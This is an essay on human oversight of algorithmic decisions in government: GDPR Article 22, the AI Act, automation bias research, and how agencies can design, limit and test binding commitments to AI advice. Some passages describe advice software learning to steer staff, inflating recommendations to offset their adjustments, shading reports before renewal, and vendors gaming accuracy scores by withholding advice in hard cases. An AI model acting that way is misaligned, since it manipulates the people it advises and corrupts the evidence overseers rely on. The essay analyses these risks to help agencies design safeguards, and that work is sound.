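Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, put their own case and contest the result. The regulation therefore doesn't forbid binding commitments. A member state could, like Louisiana, pass a law that binds officials to a score, provided the law included suitable safeguards.

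### When following a score by habit counts as an automated decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors it used and their weights secret. It said that it only passed on information and that its clients made the decisions.

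The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), nevertheless ruled that producing the score is already an automated decision under Article 22, because lenders draw so strongly on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The German court had also warned that otherwise OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allows such scoring.

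No rule required the banks to follow the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depended on a factual finding about how they used it. A habit of compliance can therefore have much the same consequences in European law as a written commitment.

An institution can pass a test based on compliance by producing overrides for show. Suppose software chooses between two options and is right nine times in ten, and managers tell staff to reject five recommendations in every hundred. If staff pick the five at random, they overturn on average 4.5 correct recommendations and 0.5 wrong ones in every hundred. The institution then looks less automated, but its accuracy falls from 90 to 86 percent.

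### What the AI Act asks of the person in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as education, asylum and criminal justice apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the delay left the oversight duties unchanged. Raposo, who thinks the act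 demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to judge AI output, and planted errors still appeared to mislead them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider has to enable awareness, but automation bias also results from workload, motivation and management, which the organisation using the system controls. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a regulator could prove that bias affected a decision only by knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided, which is often unknown. They suggest that the coming standards should refer to current research on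 how people use AI.

### The objection that oversight protects the system

Requiring human oversight can do harm if it persuades the public that somebody is catching the errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people noticing when an algorithm is wrong, which they mostly cannot do. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

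Green's other objection is that oversight policies let leaders and vendors take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its failures on whoever was operating it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

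The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult a risk score at sentencing, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's assurance means little.

The evidence on overrides is less one-sided than this suggests. Green himself cites the Allegheny County screeners, who resisted many of the faulty scores. In the later study, a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm. Even mistaken overrides can be useful, because they show what happens when staff reject the advice.

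Other writers acknowledge the risk of token oversight and try to specify what would make oversight real. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes judging oversight by whether it reduces risk, and asks when it does so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies two tests: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons and be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, failed both. The system denied people food despite a constitutional commitment to provide it, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

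These replies don't answer Green's point that if a city should not be scanning faces in the street at all, a more effective check on the matches makes the practice easier to defend. The two sides are close on whether staff can correct a tool, because Green wants agencies to find out. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in a published report, test how people use it (first with volunteers, then with its own practitioners), and win approval from the public or an elected body before adopting it. These requirements would have caught many of the problems in the cases described earlier. For example, Australia's aged care department would have had to show before the launch that assessors could safely do without an override.

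### Deciding before seeing the advice

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for procedures that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

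| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing procedures made people much better at resisting bad advice, but they still did far worse than people who never saw it. The three designs worked about equally well. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people also made less use of good advice. Based on the averages, participants were right about 72 percent of the time when they saw correct advice immediately and about 67 percent of the time when they saw it under the procedures.

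Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted the same way, the procedures would have gained 1.9 percentage points on the bad advice (0.1 × 19) and lost 4.5 on the good (0.9 × 5). This estimate is rough because the overall difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but it agrees with the earlier finding that people need to be more selective as AI improves.

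Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, on whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The measures tested helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

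Most of those experiments also had people decide before they saw the advice, because researchers need the first answer to measure reliance. Much of the evidence for automation bias therefore comes from people, including the dermatology physicians, who had already committed to an answer.

The three designs take very different amounts of time. For an agency with 5,000 cases a year, a 30-second wait adds about 42 hours of staff time. Staff who decide first do the whole job without help, so an agency that bought software to save time would lose most of the saving. Staff may also resent the procedures. Buçinca's participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can lower performance.

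The better reason for having caseworkers decide before they see the software's advice may be the record this leaves. An agency that stores the caseworker's own answer alongside the software's can see how often the software changes a decision, and for whom. It can also use the first answers to tell a diligent office from an overloaded one, which it can't do with a compliance rate. Doing this in one case out of ten, chosen at random, would be enough.

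### Letting people adjust the advice

People may accept an algorithm more readily if they can alter its answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. How much they could change the forecasts made little difference, so they seemed to want only some control.

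Letting staff make small adjustments to a formula's recommendations can help an agency whose staff reject sound advice, but it is a weak check on the formula's errors. Suppose assessors may move a home care award up or down by 5 hours a month. If the formula recommends 40 hours and the client needs 43, the assessor can correct it. If the client needs 70, the assessor can raise the award only to 45, and may feel more responsible for it than if no adjustment were allowed. Staff with a small allowance can end up following the formula almost as closely as if it were mandatory, while the agency continues to describe the decision as human.

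The adjustments are still informative. If assessors keep adding the full 5 hours for clients with dementia, the formula probably gives those clients too few. But an advisor that learns from final awards can offset the adjustments, just as Xu and Dean's algorithm exaggerated to a cautious loan manager. If assessors usually take off 5 hours, the advisor does best by adding 5 to its recommendation.

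### Saying nothing when the software is unsure

A recommendation puts pressure on the person who receives it, because a mistake made against advice looks worse than the same mistake made without advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this pressure. Suppose a judge thinks releasing someone who then offends is as bad as jailing someone who would not have. She should release anyone whose chance of offending is below 50 percent. Now suppose the software recommends jail, and the added blame for a mistaken release doubles its harm in her eyes. She will release only people whose chance is below one in three. If she puts someone's chance at 40 percent after weighing everything, including the recommendation, she will jail a person she believes she should release.

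McLaughlin and Spiess proved that this pressure can make any recommendation worse than none. They propose that the software give no recommendation in cases where it is uncertain, since the person's own knowledge is most likely to matter there. If withholding a recommendation attracts no extra blame, such software can always be designed so that decisions are at least as good as the better of the judge alone and the software alone.

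*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Engineering applicants were always good, so participants needed no help with them. Of the other applicants, 60 percent of those for sales and 40 percent of those for communications were good. Someone who made perfect use of only the job or only the personality type would have been right 76 percent of the time.

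| Advice that participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best prediction for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The same prediction, withheld for uncertain personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants, withheld for uncertain types | 80.1% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants, never withheld | 81.6% |

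Withholding the ordinary prediction added 2.6 points. Designing the advice for the cases where people needed help added 5.4, and withholding some of that advice brought no further gain. The last two results are too close to tell apart statistically, but the simpler design, without withholding, was at least as good.

People also beat the algorithm here, unlike in the used-car experiment. Participants with the best advice rejected about a quarter of it, mostly for good reason, because they knew something the algorithm did not. Xu's test favours leaving the decision to a person in this situation. The situation was also unusually clear, because participants could see a chart of how job and personality determined quality, and an explanation of the algorithm they were using. Even so, 376 of the 961 who received advice answered a question about it wrongly, and among those 376 the differences between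 designs were mostly too noisy to detect.

Agencies that train software to give this kind of advice should know that the same training can teach it to steer people, because it has to predict how staff will respond and choose the recommendation that leads to the best final decision. A vendor scored on the accuracy of the advice it gives could also raise its score by having the software stay silent in every hard case, so the agency should set the rule for silence itself. Dixon makes a related recommendation, that an AI's authority should depend mainly on outside evidence of its reliability, not on the confidence it reports.

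### Limits that belong in the commitment

An agency that does bind itself can still choose which cases the commitment covers, when it ends, and what evidence its renewal will depend on. The arguments for the terms below come from the models of influence described earlier. Nobody appears to have tested these terms in a trial.

The scope of the software's authority should depend on facts the software doesn't produce, so that it can't extend that authority by raising scores. For example, a rule could cover every claim under $500 or every renewal of an existing permit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests matching oversight to the stakes, with a person deciding each case that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. The software's authority can also shrink when evidence of its performance worsens. In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept adjusting the AI's weight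 did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that pulled decisions back toward a trusted alternative did better when the AI was persistently poor.

If a commitment to follow AI advice expires after three years, its supporters have to show that it worked to get it renewed. Without an expiry date, critics have to prove that it is failing, using whatever data the agency chose to collect. The agency also has to keep enough trained staff to decide cases themselves, or it won't be able to let the commitment lapse.

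Reviews create their own incentive to shade advice. In the earlier example, shading the last report before a permanent renewal was worthwhile if it raised the chance of renewal by more than 1.1 percentage points. Managers can weaken this incentive by giving equal weight to all ten periods of the contract. If shading every report would raise the chance of renewal by 10 points, shading only the last one would raise it by 1 point, which is too little to be worthwhile. Shading all ten would also lose more than it gained.

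The evidence used at renewal should come from a source independent of the system and its vendor. naviHealth's staff were under pressure to match its predictions, so the number of patients who returned to hospital, counted by the hospitals, would have been a better measure than length of stay. For a child protection tool, the agency could use injuries recorded by doctors instead of reports entered on a form that the vendor designed. The agency should choose the measure before the term begins, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

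### A sample of cases decided without the advice

When an agency is bound to follow AI advice, good outcomes might have happened without it. To find out whether the advice caused them, the agency can have staff decide a random share of cases without seeing the recommendation, and compare the results. This is simpler than the lottery used to reward honest forecasts, because staff choose the option they think best and nobody has to carry out one drawn at random.

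Suppose about 20 percent of families suffer further harm when staff decide, and the agency wants to know if the binding advice has raised that figure by 3 percentage points. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. Statisticians turn these two choices into a multiplier of 2.8² (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the detection, squared), or 7.84. A yes-or-no result with a 20 percent chance has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If the agency holds out 5 percent of cases, the other group is 19 times as large, so the number of held-out cases it needs is

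7.84 × 0.16 × (1 + 1/19) / 0.03² ≈ 1,470.

At one case in twenty, that means about 29,300 cases in all. An agency with 5,000 cases a year would wait almost six years for an answer, about twice the length of a three-year commitment. The table shows how a larger share shortens the wait.

| Share decided without advice | Held-out cases needed | Total cases needed | Years at 5,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
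| 5% | 1,470 | 29,300 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 15,500 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 8,700 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2,790 | 5,600 | 1.1 |

This agency should therefore hold out about one case in ten, or accept that with a 5 percent sample it can reliably detect only differences of about 4.2 points or more by the first renewal. Small agencies could pool their results. Studying rare harms requires many more cases. To detect a rise from 2 to 2.3 percent with a 5 percent sample, the agencies would need about 360,000 cases, of which 18,000 would be held out.

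If staff do worse than the software by 3 percentage points, about 44 of the 1,470 families in the sample will suffer harm that they would otherwise have avoided. But if the software does worse by the same margin, the commitment will harm about 840 of the other 27,900 families, and without a sample that harm might go unnoticed.

To keep the comparison fair, a computer should assign cases at random, because staff would tend to hold out the ones that worry them. The vendor should not know which cases are in the sample. People who don't know who made each decision should follow up both groups in the same way. Staff who have watched the software work for five years may still imitate it even when they can't see its answer, which would hide some of its effect.

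The sample also keeps at least some staff practiced at making decisions, and it produces records that the advice has not influenced. If the agency added a third group, in which staff see the advice and may reject it, it could directly compare discretion with obligation. None of the studies described earlier did this. The third group would need roughly as many cases as the held-out group to give the same precision.

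### When a binding rule may still be better

An agency should consider binding its staff to an algorithm's advice when it has good evidence that their overrides are mostly errors. The study of bail judges is the clearest example of such evidence. Green's own scheme allows for this where a decision needs little discretion and rigorous, public tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable. In those cases he would rely mainly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. The evidence has to come from the agency's own cases and staff, since overrides that do harm in one court may help in another.

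Equal treatment can justify a rule even when overrides are accurate on average. Suppose one benefits office overturns 5 percent of refusals and another overturns 30 percent. Both may be trying to help, but what an applicant receives depends on where they live. For a tax allowance or a place on a waiting list, many people would accept a few more mistakes so that everyone with the same facts gets the same answer. The argument is weaker for sentencing or child protection, where the facts that matter most may not be in the file.

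Discretion can also invite favouritism or bribery. An official who can overturn a refusal could take a bribe to do it, and a binding rule removes that power. It would also have stopped Virginia's judges from making more exceptions for white defendants than for black ones, though it would have preserved any bias in the scores themselves.

A binding rule adopted to prevent corruption needs independent checks on the data, because the dishonesty can move to the people who record the answers, as it did with Colombia's poverty scores. If a false entry earns an official $500 and inspectors recheck one file in ten, a penalty of more than $5,000 will deter an official who thinks only about money. Held-out cases would restore some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove, so the agency could assign them to a panel whose members learn which cases they have only on the day they decide them.
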